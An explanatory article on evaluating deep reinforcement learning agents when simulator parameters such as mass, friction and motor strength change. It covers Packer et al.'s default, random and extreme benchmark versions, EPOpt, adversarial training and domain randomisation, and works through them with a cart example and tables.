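# Testing deep reinforcement learning agents under changed physical parameters: Packer et al. (2018) and the related experiments

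## Background: agents, simulators and physical parameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. In continuous control, the tasks are physical, such as balancing a pole on a cart, making a legged figure run or flying a drone. Most of the learning happens in simulators, where a robot can fall over many times at little cost. A simulator needs values for physical parameters such as the mass of a leg or the friction of the floor, and researchers have usually trained and tested each agent with the same values. A high score on such a test does not show whether the agent could still make the figure run if its leg were a fifth heavier.

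*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fixed test of how well agents perform when physical parameters change, with default, randomly varied and more extreme versions of each task. This study and the related experiments use a few formal ideas, most of which can be illustrated with one line of arithmetic.

### Agents, policies and returns

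Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state *s*. For a pole on a cart, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The agent picks an action *a*, here a push to the left or right. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state *s′*, and a reward function gives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

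A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run of the simulator from reset to end, and the return is the total reward collected during it. In the pole-balancing task that Packer and colleagues used, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps, so the maximum return is 200. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, often with later rewards discounted slightly.

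The physical parameters affect only the transition function. If the pole is heavier, the same push in the same state leads to a different next state, but the goal and the reward function do not change.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is one of two training algorithms that are common in this literature. It trains two networks together, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the expected return from each state. The actor is the policy, and training makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turned out worse. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

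PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from the same kind of comparison but discourages large changes to the policy. It divides the new policy's probability of taking an action by the old policy's, and clips this ratio to a range around 1, so that one batch of episodes gives little incentive to move the policy far. PPO is still in everyday use. *AdaptManip* (2026), for example, describes a humanoid robot that lifts and delivers objects using policies trained with it. Neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling changed physics, which is why Packer and colleagues call them "vanilla".

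### Physical parameters as context

Describing training under one set of masses and testing under another requires a model that covers a family of tasks. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context *c* to an ordinary Markov decision process. The context is sampled from a probability distribution at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. It can be anything that picks out one member of the family, such as the random seed that generates a video game level. In physical tests, it is the list of values for environment parameters such as mass, friction coefficient and motor strength. Each value of *c* gives an ordinary Markov decision process, and training and testing differ only in the set of contexts they draw from.

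The definition leaves open whether the agent can see the context. If it cannot, the agent observes positions and speeds but lacks a number that governs how they follow one another, and the only way to find that number is to watch how the system responds. (Whether a benchmark should simply supply the number is a separate argument.)

A test measures interpolation if its contexts come from the range used in training, and extrapolation if they come from outside it. When several parameters vary, a test can also measure what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which it combines values that appeared only separately in training, such as a heavy robot and a slippery floor.

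The simplest measure of what goes wrong is the generalisation gap:

gap = (average return over training contexts) − (average return over test contexts)

A policy can have a small gap between training and test performance because it does badly in both. A policy that acts at random, for example, will have a gap near zero. The gap can also mislead when the test contexts are easier or harder than the training ones, because then even the best possible policy would show a difference. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging algorithms mainly by their test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

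### A system with one hidden number

Suppose the state is a single number *x*, the distance of a cart from its mark. The agent chooses a push *a*, and the next position is

x′ = x + k·a

where *k* is the strength of the motor. The agent sees *x* but not *k*, and the goal is to bring *x* to zero and keep it there.

If *k* is always 1 during training, the best policy is a = −x, which puts the cart on the mark in one step. If the motor is then made twice as strong (*k* = 2), the same policy gives x′ = x − 2x = −x, so the cart overshoots to the mirror-image position, then back, and never settles. With *k* above 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

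Under any rule of the form a = −g·x, the next position is (1 − k·g)·x. The cart settles whenever the factor 1 − k·g lies between −1 and 1. Suppose training uses two motors, k = 0.5 and k = 1.5, equally often. The average squared error after one step, starting from x = 1, is

½·[(1 − 0.5g)² + (1 − 1.5g)²]

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5g = 4, so g = 0.8. The average motor strength is still 1. The spread alone pulls the best gain below 1, because a strong motor turns an oversized push into an even more oversized movement. Here is the share of the error that each rule leaves after one step, with a minus sign for overshoot:

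| Motor strength k | a = −x | a = −0.8x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2.4 | −1.4 | −0.92 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.4 |

The second rule interpolates at k = 1, where it leaves a fifth of the error and the tuned rule leaves none. This loss of accuracy is the trade-off for robustness. The second rule also extrapolates, settling at k = 2 and at every value below 2.5. Training on varied motors raised the limit from 2 to 2.5, but beyond 2.5 the second rule fails in the same way as the tuned rule did.

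The robust rule leaves less error than the tuned one only on strong motors, those with *k* above about 1.11. The tuned rule does better even at *k* = 0.5, one of the two motors on which the robust rule trained. Averaged over the two training motors, the robust rule reduces the squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20.

The same example shows that a small generalisation gap does not mean a policy performs well. Suppose the return is minus the squared error after one step from x = 1, and the test motor has k = 2. The tuned rule scores 0 in training and −1 in the test, a gap of 1. The robust rule scores −0.20 and −0.36, a gap of 0.16. A policy that never pushes leaves the cart where it was and scores −1 in both, a gap of 0.

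Both rules so far are fixed. A robust policy of this kind has to work acceptably with every motor, and as Packer and colleagues note, it may give up performance in many settings to avoid failing in a few. An adaptive policy with memory can avoid most of this loss. After one push it has *x*, *a* and *x′*, so it can compute k = (x′ − x)/a and choose −x′/k as the next push. For example, both fixed rules diverge when k = 3. If the adaptive policy starts at x = 1 with a push of −0.8, the cart moves to −1.4. The policy then computes k = (−1.4 − 1)/(−0.8) = 3 and pushes by about 0.47, which stops the cart on the mark, so only the first step is inaccurate.

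This arithmetic makes memory look somewhat more useful than it is, because it assumes that the measurements are free of noise and that the policy already knows the right equation. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each time step to the next, has to learn something equivalent to that equation from the motors it was trained on. What it learns is not guaranteed to hold at k = 3.

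Control engineers worked on this problem well before deep learning. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed a control law for a system of the same type and compared it with two simpler strategies. A certainty-equivalence controller treats its current estimate of *k* as exact. A cautious controller pushes less when the estimate is uncertain, which is the effect of the 0.8. A dual controller also chooses its pushes partly to improve its estimate of *k*.

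### Which failures count as overfitting

The policy a = −x relies on k = 1, which is true in training but not in the test. This is the kind of overfitting that matters when testing agents under changed physical parameters. "Overfitting" also refers to failures that occur when the physics stays the same, but evidence about those failures does not necessarily apply when the physics changes.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish within-task from out-of-task generalisation. Within-task generalisation means doing well on new runs of the same simulator, where the random seed changes only the starting position or the goal. Out-of-task generalisation means doing well when the simulator itself has changed. In one of their tasks, Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends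 on the seed. PPO policies trained on a single seed averaged a return of about −101 on 100 unseen seeds, compared with −53 for policies trained on five seeds and −50 for those trained on a hundred. The single-seed policies had memorised one target, and training on a few targets was enough to prevent this. The number of seeds needed depends on the task, however. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one to hit, even a hundred training seeds did not close the gap between performance on training seeds and on unseen ones.

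Their two out-of-task experiments widened the range of starting states and added noise to the agent's observations, but did not change mass or friction. Training on more seeds gave lasting protection against the wider range of starting states but helped much less against noise. At the highest noise level, the policy trained on a hundred seeds scored −94 and the policy trained on one seed scored −115. Training with varied starting states did not make the agent robust in general, which is a reason to test changed physics directly.

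A trained agent can fail after an even smaller change. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering segments of track. They then started the agent from its usual position with one segment already filled in, which if anything puts it closer to finishing the level. In that example, its reward fell by an order of magnitude. The rules of the game stayed the same, and Witty and colleagues did not study changes to the transition function, which they classed as transfer learning.

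Even before these deep-learning results, researchers worried about testing on a single environment. In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned of "environment overfitting" in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. In their account, the designer overfits the learning algorithm to a simulator by generating unlimited data and trying out learning rates and state representations until the algorithm suits that one simulator. In the extreme case, a program could contain the optimal policy for a familiar benchmark from the outset and beat every program that learns.

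Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing the test environments from a distribution, so that designers could not learn through tuning which one the agent would face. As a demonstration, they tried 3,024 configurations of each of three kinds of agent on 25 sampled environments, then ran the best configuration of each kind on 100 new ones. An agent that adjusted itself to the range of observations it met did about as well as one given the correct range beforehand, and clearly better than one with a single wide range built in. They acknowledge that they designed the setup to favour the adjusting agent. The environments differed in random disturbances, transformations of the observations and starting states, but not in masses or friction. Later work adopted the sampling of environments.

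Their paper also distinguishes fitting from overfitting, which are easy to confuse when a policy fails a physical test. Fitting is specialising in the conditions one cares about, which is desirable, while overfitting is specialising in the evaluation at the expense of those conditions. If the cart's motor will always have strength 1, then a = −x is the right policy, and its failure at k = 2 is not a defect. Failure under changed physics also doesn't always show that a policy learned the wrong thing, because some settings make the task impossible for any policy, such as k = 0, where the motor cannot move the cart.

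### From simulator to robot

In robotics, an agent trained in simulation must work on a real machine, whose masses and frictions the simulator matches only roughly. The common remedy is domain randomisation, which draws new environment parameters for each training episode, in the hope that the ranges are wide enough to cover the real machine. *SwingBot* (2026), which studies a humanoid that swings from bar to bar, uses typical ranges. It scales the mass of each link by 0.9 to 1.1, joint friction by 0.3 to 2.0 and arm motor strength by 0.6 to 1.2. Researchers often choose what to vary based on experience with the hardware. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the ankles of a real humanoid proved too stiff on first deployment, so the team added rough terrain to the randomised training.

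A small laboratory study suggests that more variation is not always better. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a hanging pendulum upright by moving a cart. Their first version, trained without randomisation, worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor voltage back and forth so violently that a plastic wheel broke in about two seconds. They then smoothed the control signal and trained several more controllers. Only the one trained with three motor parameters varying by up to 5 per cent succeeded in the laboratory. Controllers trained without randomisation failed there, although they had reached the upright region in all 100 runs of undisturbed simulation. Controllers trained with four parameters, or all of them, varying by up to 10 per cent also failed.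 Because the number of parameters and the width of the ranges changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, and Xu and Tran themselves call the evidence limited. The result is consistent with the cart example, in which a wider spread of motors makes the best fixed rule more conservative.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) combined very wide randomisation with a policy that has memory, aiming for one policy that could fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They argue that a memoryless policy has to be conservative under randomisation, because in a critical moment it must choose the action that saves the weakest drone in the training range, even if the drone it is flying has thrust to spare. They first tried to train a single recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning, but it showed no sign of converging. They then sampled 1,000 simulated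 quadrotors with plausible combinations of mass, size, thrust, inertia and motor delay, and trained a separate policy on each by reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained one small recurrent network, with 2,084 parameters, to reproduce the motor commands of all 1,000 policies. This network receives only the history of its own observations and commands, with no information about which quadrotor it is flying.

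Eschmann and colleagues then checked whether the network's hidden state encoded something like *k*. A linear formula could predict a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the hidden state with an R² of 0.949 (where 1 is perfect prediction), although they had not trained the network to estimate that ratio.

The same network flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. According to PX4's *RAPTOR* documentation, the flight-control software now offers the network as an experimental module. On the Crazyflie, a research drone of about 35 grams, the network's average error on a fast figure-eight was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained only for that drone.

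The team reports that nine of the ten real drones lay within the training range in the respects that matter most, so those flights are mainly evidence about interpolation. For a harder test of extrapolation, they simulated a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, well above the training maximum of 5. The policy kept the drone under control and could follow agile paths, but with a substantial error in height. When they capped the drone's thrust at a ratio of 5, the tracking became excellent again.

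## Two earlier tests with altered robot bodies: EPOpt and robust adversarial training

Before Packer and colleagues proposed their protocol, two groups had tested simulated walking robots with heavier or lighter torsos and on rougher or smoother floors. Each group used the test to show that its new training method helped. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) varied the robot's body during training and learned only from the worst episodes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) kept the body fixed and trained a second agent to push the robot off balance.

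Both groups built on TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the forerunner of PPO. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities. The policies were small networks without memory and received no information about mass or friction, so both methods aim for a robust policy rather than an adaptive one.

### How EPOpt trains a policy

One iteration of EPOpt has four steps:

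1. Draw 240 sets of environment parameters from a chosen distribution, which gives 240 slightly different robots.
2. Run the current policy for one episode of up to 1,000 time steps on each robot.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst fraction, ε. With ε = 0.1, this leaves 24 episodes.
4. Update the policy with TRPO on those episodes alone.

With ε = 1 the method keeps every episode and becomes ordinary domain randomisation. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training was unstable if they used a small ε from the start, because a policy that learns only from its failures has little chance to discover good behaviour. When they compared values of ε, they therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the smaller value for the next 100.

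The quantity that EPOpt tries to maximise is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average outcome in the worst fraction ε of cases. If J(p) is the policy's expected return on a robot with parameters p, then

CVaR = average of J(p) over the robots with J(p) ≤ y

where y is the cut-off that a fraction ε of the robots fall at or below. With ε = 1 this is the average over all robots. As ε shrinks towards zero, it approaches the return on the single worst robot, which is the traditional target in robust control.

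Suppose ten robots earn returns of 400, 900, 2,600, 2,900, 3,000, 3,100, 3,200, 3,300, 3,300 and 3,400. The average is 2,610. With ε = 0.2, the CVaR is the average of the two lowest returns, 650. Now suppose a more careful gait would earn 600 more on each of the two worst robots and 200 less on each of the other eight. This would lower the average to 2,570 but raise the CVaR to 1,250, so ordinary domain randomisation favours the old gait and EPOpt favours the new one.

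EPOpt only approximates this objective, because the formula ranks robots by their expected return, while the algorithm runs a single episode on each robot and ranks those episodes. If the 900 in the example came from an easy robot that happened to stumble, it would still count among the worst two, and a difficult robot that had a lucky episode would be left out. EPOpt therefore penalises unreliable behaviour on easy robots as well as poor behaviour on hard ones.

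### EPOpt on Hopper and HalfCheetah

Rajeswaran and colleagues used two standard tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot with three powered joints, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot with six. Both move in a vertical plane and must travel forward as fast as possible. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed plus 1 for staying up, minus a small penalty for effort, and the episode ends if the robot falls.

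Four parameters varied during training. Each followed a normal distribution with upper and lower limits, so middling robots were more common than extreme ones:

| Parameter | Hopper: mean (limits) | HalfCheetah: mean (limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.0) | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.0) |
| Ground friction | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
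| Joint inertia | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.125 (0.05 to 0.2) |

The first experiment changed only Hopper's torso mass. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained three policies with plain TRPO, one each at masses of 3, 6 and 9, and a fourth with EPOpt on masses drawn from around 6. They tested all four across a range of masses. Each single-mass policy became unstable at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on, and the hopper fell over as it tried to move forward. The EPOpt policy succeeded at almost every mass tested.

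In the second experiment all four parameters varied during training, and the test used a grid of parameter values. These are the Hopper returns across the grid, including those of a TRPO policy trained only on the average robot:

| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robot only | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| Varied robots, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
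| Varied robots, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Varied robots, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above about 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on one robot failed on more than half of the grid, while the policy trained with ε = 0.1 failed on less than a tenth.

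Varying the robots alone raised the mean return by about 1,500. Concentrating on the worst tenth of episodes then lowered the mean by about 160 but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing the training further, to the worst twentieth (ε = 0.05), made every figure in the table worse.

The table does not show how much these figures would vary if the training were repeated. Some variation seems likely, because the results did not improve steadily as ε decreased. With ε = 0.5, for instance, the 10th percentile was 1,196, lower than with ε = 1.

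In the cart example, a rule that worked for several motors was less accurate on the average one. Hopper shows little sign of this trade-off. The policy trained on one robot scored lower than the policies trained with ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, even at the 90th percentile, where one would expect a specialist to do well. Because that policy gained little from specialising, Hopper is a clearer case of overfitting than the cart.

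For HalfCheetah, Rajeswaran and colleagues published only a heatmap, which shows that the policy trained on the worst episodes again did well across the training distribution.

These results mainly concern interpolation, since Rajeswaran and colleagues chose training distributions broad enough that no test robot was far from them. They tested extrapolation in one further Hopper experiment by fixing the torso mass at 6 during training, varying only the other three parameters, and then changing the mass in the test. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied in training. Varying the friction and joint properties thus gave some protection against changes in mass that the policy had not been trained on.

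The second part of EPOpt changes the training distribution after a few trials on the target robot. It keeps the parameter values that best explain the observed movements and retrains the policy on robots sampled from around those values. In a test with one Hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial distribution, the policy reached a return above 2,500 after five episodes on the target. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes to match the policy that EPOpt found after 11. This result is not comparable with the others because here the method could learn from the test robot.

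### Pushing the robot instead of altering it

EPOpt requires someone to list in advance the parameters that might change. Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody could list them all, and propose treating any difference between training and test as an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force on the feet against the direction of motion. A policy that can withstand every such force should also withstand a change in the physics.

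Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains two agents in the same simulator. The protagonist controls the robot's joints. The adversary observes the same state and applies forces at points that the researchers choose, such as the foot of Hopper, or the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The protagonist learns for some iterations while the adversary's policy stays fixed, and then the roles switch. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could overfit to its particular pushes.

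A limit on the adversary's force takes the place of ε. The method is ordinary training when the limit is zero, but when it is very high, the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task, and the protagonist learns nothing useful. Pinto and colleagues describe their method as another way to optimise the CVaR, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller ε. This is an analogy, as they do not derive which force limit matches which ε.

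The cart from the background section shows the idea's appeal and a possible weakness. A motor of strength *k* moves the cart by k·a, which equals a + (k − 1)·a, the effect of a normal motor plus an extra push of (k − 1)·a.

But suppose the motor stays at k = 1 in training while an adversary adds a push of up to *c* in either direction. Under the rule a = −g·x, the largest possible error after one step is

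|1 − g|·|x| + c

This is smallest when g = 1, so the adversary does not make the policy more cautious. The best rule is still a = −x, under which x never settles when k = 2. A gentler action reduces the extra push from a strong motor, because that push grows with the action, but it does not change the adversary's limit.

A walking robot is far more complicated than a cart. Pushes might force it to practise recovering from awkward postures that a heavier torso might also cause. Only experiments can show whether training against forces protects a robot against changes to its body.

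### Testing with sweeps and heatmaps

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO. For each task they trained 50 policies with different random seeds, all at the simulator's default mass and friction, and then tested the policies in two ways.

A one-parameter sweep changes one parameter in steps, keeps the others at their defaults, and plots the average return at each value. (The background section's table of motor strengths is a small sweep.) The plot shows where a policy starts to fail and whether it fails gradually or suddenly. A heatmap varies two parameters at once and uses colour to show the return for each combination. It can reveal failures that two separate sweeps would miss, such as when a robot can handle a heavy torso and a slippery floor separately but not together.

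Heatmaps do not extend easily to more than two parameters. Testing ten values of each parameter requires 100 settings for two parameters and 10,000 for four. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four parameters in training but drew heatmaps only for torso mass and friction, which they had found to matter most.

The mass sweep covered four tasks: a pendulum on a cart, HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. The axes in the conference version of *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* show the approximate ranges. HalfCheetah's torso mass ran from about 3 to 8 (default 6.36), and Hopper's from about 2 to 4.5 (default 3.53). The pendulum's mass went up to about 250, roughly fifty times its default of 4.89.

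Pinto and colleagues report that RARL policies kept significantly higher returns than TRPO policies as the mass changed. When friction moved away from its default value, the TRPO policies' returns fell sharply, while the RARL policies' returns fell less. Heatmaps for Hopper and HalfCheetah, in which mass and friction varied together, show higher returns for RARL at most combinations.

The training never varied the robot's body, so every altered value in these tests requires extrapolation. The results therefore support the idea that practice against forces can carry over to changed physics, although the cart is a counterexample. The size of the benefit is hard to judge, because Pinto and colleagues present the sweeps as graphs without a table of values and do not specify whether the averages cover all 50 policies or repeated episodes of the best one.

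RARL also changed how well the policies did on the unaltered robot. These are the returns of the best policy from each method, with no change and no adversary:

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2D | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, RARL already led at the default mass, which may explain part of its lead at other masses. Hopper gives a cleaner comparison, but only if the sweep across masses used each method's best policy. Those two policies scored almost the same at the default mass, whereas RARL had the higher average over all 50 policies.

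A more basic limitation is that Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with training on a single, undisturbed robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues had already found that simply varying the robot during training nearly doubled Hopper's average return across their grid. The RARL experiments included no policy trained this way, so they cannot show whether a learned adversary does better than this simpler method.

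### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

Both papers test Hopper and HalfCheetah under changed mass and friction, but their results can't be compared directly because the setups differ. Hopper's friction ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 in EPOpt's training distribution and from about 0.7 to 1.15 in the RARL heatmap, so the two ranges do not overlap. The default Hopper torso mass in the RARL experiments, 3.53, would have been one of the lightest in the EPOpt experiments. Hopper's state also has 12 numbers in one paper and 11 in the other.

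The choice of range can decide which policy looks better. In the cart example, the tuned rule a = −x settles for motor strengths below 2, and the robust rule a = −0.8x settles below 2.5. Suppose a test draws *k* evenly from a range and counts how often the cart settles:

| Test range for k | a = −x settles | a = −0.8x settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 0% | 0% |

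The robust rule looks twice as good on one range and no different on the other two. The comparison also depends on the measure, since the tuned rule would do slightly better on the first range if the test used the average squared error after one step (0.083 against 0.093).

Return is a particularly awkward measure for walking robots because it combines several things. Under EPOpt's reward for Hopper, a robot that stood still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000, while a fast one that fell halfway through could earn more. Packer and colleagues add that different implementations of the same task can have different reward functions, and that a heavier torso can change the reward by changing how much energy the robot uses. Instead of return, they measured the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached a stated goal.

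Packer et al. also complained that each study of generalisation had used its own environments, variations and procedures, so there was no way to tell which method worked best. In their common test, EPOpt helped PPO on some tasks but generally failed to train when combined with A2C. They did not test RARL.

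## How Packer et al. built their test: default, random and extreme parameter ranges

Rajeswaran's and Pinto's groups had each chosen their own masses and frictions, so their results could not be compared. To make results comparable, Packer and colleagues fixed in advance the tasks, the range of every parameter, the amount of training and the definition of success. They also ruled out further training during the test, so a policy can react to what it observes, but its network's weights do not change.

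Each task comes in three versions. Deterministic (D) uses the simulator's default parameter values, Random (R) draws values from a range around those defaults, and Extreme (E) draws values from outside that range. D represents the usual practice of training on one fixed simulator. R represents the variety of conditions in which developers could feasibly collect training data, and E represents edge cases that developers did not train for but that the agent must handle once deployed.

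### Six tasks and sixteen parameters

Four of the tasks are classic control problems from Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, and the other two are walking robots:

- CartPole: the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps.
- MountainCar: a car in a valley has 200 steps to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed.
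- Acrobot: two links hang from a bar, with a motor at the joint between them. The agent has 500 steps to swing the free end one link's length above the bar.
- Pendulum: the agent applies a variable force to hold a single pendulum upright, in an episode of 200 steps.
- HalfCheetah and Hopper: the two-legged and one-legged robots have up to 1,000 steps to walk along a track.

In CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, the agent chooses from two or three actions, so only the other three tasks are continuous control in the strict sense.

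Hopper and HalfCheetah differ slightly from the robots in the earlier experiments. They come from Roboschool, which OpenAI built on the Bullet physics engine as a free alternative to the MuJoCo tasks, re-tuning the robots to move more realistically. The parameters differ too. Packer and colleagues varied the torso's density instead of its mass, and they describe their friction parameter as the sliding friction of the joints, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues varied ground friction.

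These are the values for all three versions, in each simulator's own units:

| Task | Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force | 10 | 5 to 15 | 1 to 5 or 15 to 20 |
| | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.25 or 0.75 to 1.0 |
| | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.5 to 1.0 |
| MountainCar | Push force | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 or 0.005 to 0.01 |
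| | Car mass | 0.0025 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.001 or 0.005 to 0.01 |
| Acrobot | Link length | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| | Link mass | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| | Moment of inertia | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| Pendulum | Length | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| | Mass | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 |
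| HalfCheetah | Power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| | Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| | Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Hopper | Power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| | Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| | Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

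Power is a factor that multiplies the forces the agent applies to the joints. Acrobot's two links always share the same values.

The extreme ranges extend much further from the default in some tasks than in others. Hopper's torso is at most 50 per cent lighter or heavier than the default, while the force in MountainCar ranges from a tenth of its default to ten times its default.

Gravity does not appear in the table, although MountainCar may include it under another name. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation gives the car's motion as

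new velocity = velocity + push·force − gravity·cos(3·position)

where push is −1, 0 or 1, force is 0.001 and gravity is 0.0025. That gravity value is the default that Packer and colleagues list as the car's mass. If they varied this number, they changed how strongly the slope pulls on the car. A real change of mass would leave that pull alone, because heavy and light cars roll down a frictionless slope equally fast, and would weaken the effect of the push instead.

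Pendulum includes small changes of gravity indirectly. For a uniform rod of length *l* and mass *m*, at an angle θ from upright and with a turning force *u* at the pivot, the angular acceleration is

(3g / 2l)·sin θ + 3u / (m·l²)

Making gravity 10 per cent stronger has the same effect as dividing the length by 1.1 and multiplying the mass by 1.21. Both values lie within R, so a policy trained on R has in effect been trained with slightly stronger gravity. For the walking robots, no similarly simple change to the three parameters reproduces stronger gravity. The later CARL benchmark allows gravity to be adjusted directly, according to AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments*.

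### How each version draws its values

Every episode starts with a reset:

1. The simulator puts the robot, cart or pendulum in a starting position, as it would in any version.
2. In D, the parameters keep their default values. In R, the simulator draws each parameter separately, with every value in its R interval equally likely. In E, it draws each parameter in the same way from its two outer intervals combined.
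3. These values stay fixed until the episode ends, and the agent receives no information about them.

Resetting Hopper in the random setting (R) might give a power of 0.71, a density of 1,180 and a friction of 0.62. In the extreme setting (E), it might give 0.47, 1,390 and 1.22, all outside their R ranges.

Because E requires every parameter to be extreme at once, it covers only the corners of the parameter space. This is easiest to see for Pendulum, which has just two parameters:

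| | Length 0.5 to 0.75 | Length 0.75 to 1.25 | Length 1.25 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass 1.25 to 1.5 | E | untested | E |
| Mass 0.75 to 1.25 | untested | R | untested |
| Mass 0.5 to 0.75 | E | untested | E |

An environment with *d* parameters has 2^d corner boxes, so Pendulum has four and Hopper has eight. Hopper's outer intervals are equally wide on both sides, so each box receives about an eighth of the test episodes.

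Other tasks are more lopsided because more of the draws fall in the wider interval. In MountainCar, the weak-push interval is 0.0004 wide and the strong-push interval is 0.005 wide, so about 93 per cent of E episodes have a strong push. Packer and colleagues suspected that such easy settings explained some odd results on the task. In CartPole, about 93 per cent of E episodes have a heavy pole.

R is not always centred on the default. The average pole mass in R is 0.275, nearly three times the default, so a policy trained on D and tested on R mostly has to balance poles heavier than the one it was trained on.

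### The untested part of the parameter space

For Hopper, the full block runs from the lowest E value to the highest E value of each parameter. R and E divide these spans as follows:

| Parameter | Full span | Share in R | Share in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.40 to 1.10 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Torso density | 500 to 1,500 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Friction | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the shares gives the volumes:

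R = 3/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/28, or about 10.7%

E = 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/28, or about 14.3%

The remaining 21/28, or 75 per cent, contains every robot that mixes ordinary and extreme values, which neither R nor E ever produces. About 36 per cent of the block has one extreme parameter and about 39 per cent has two. The untested share is also about three quarters for the other tasks with three parameters, and about half for Pendulum and MountainCar. It grows with the number of parameters, and would be seven eighths with four parameters if R and E each took half of every span.

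The gap matters because mixed cases are common in practice. A robot that picks up a heavy load has a heavy body but its usual motors and joints. Pinto and colleagues had tested this kind of change in their mass sweeps. One also cannot tell from a low score in E whether the mass, the power or the friction caused the failure.

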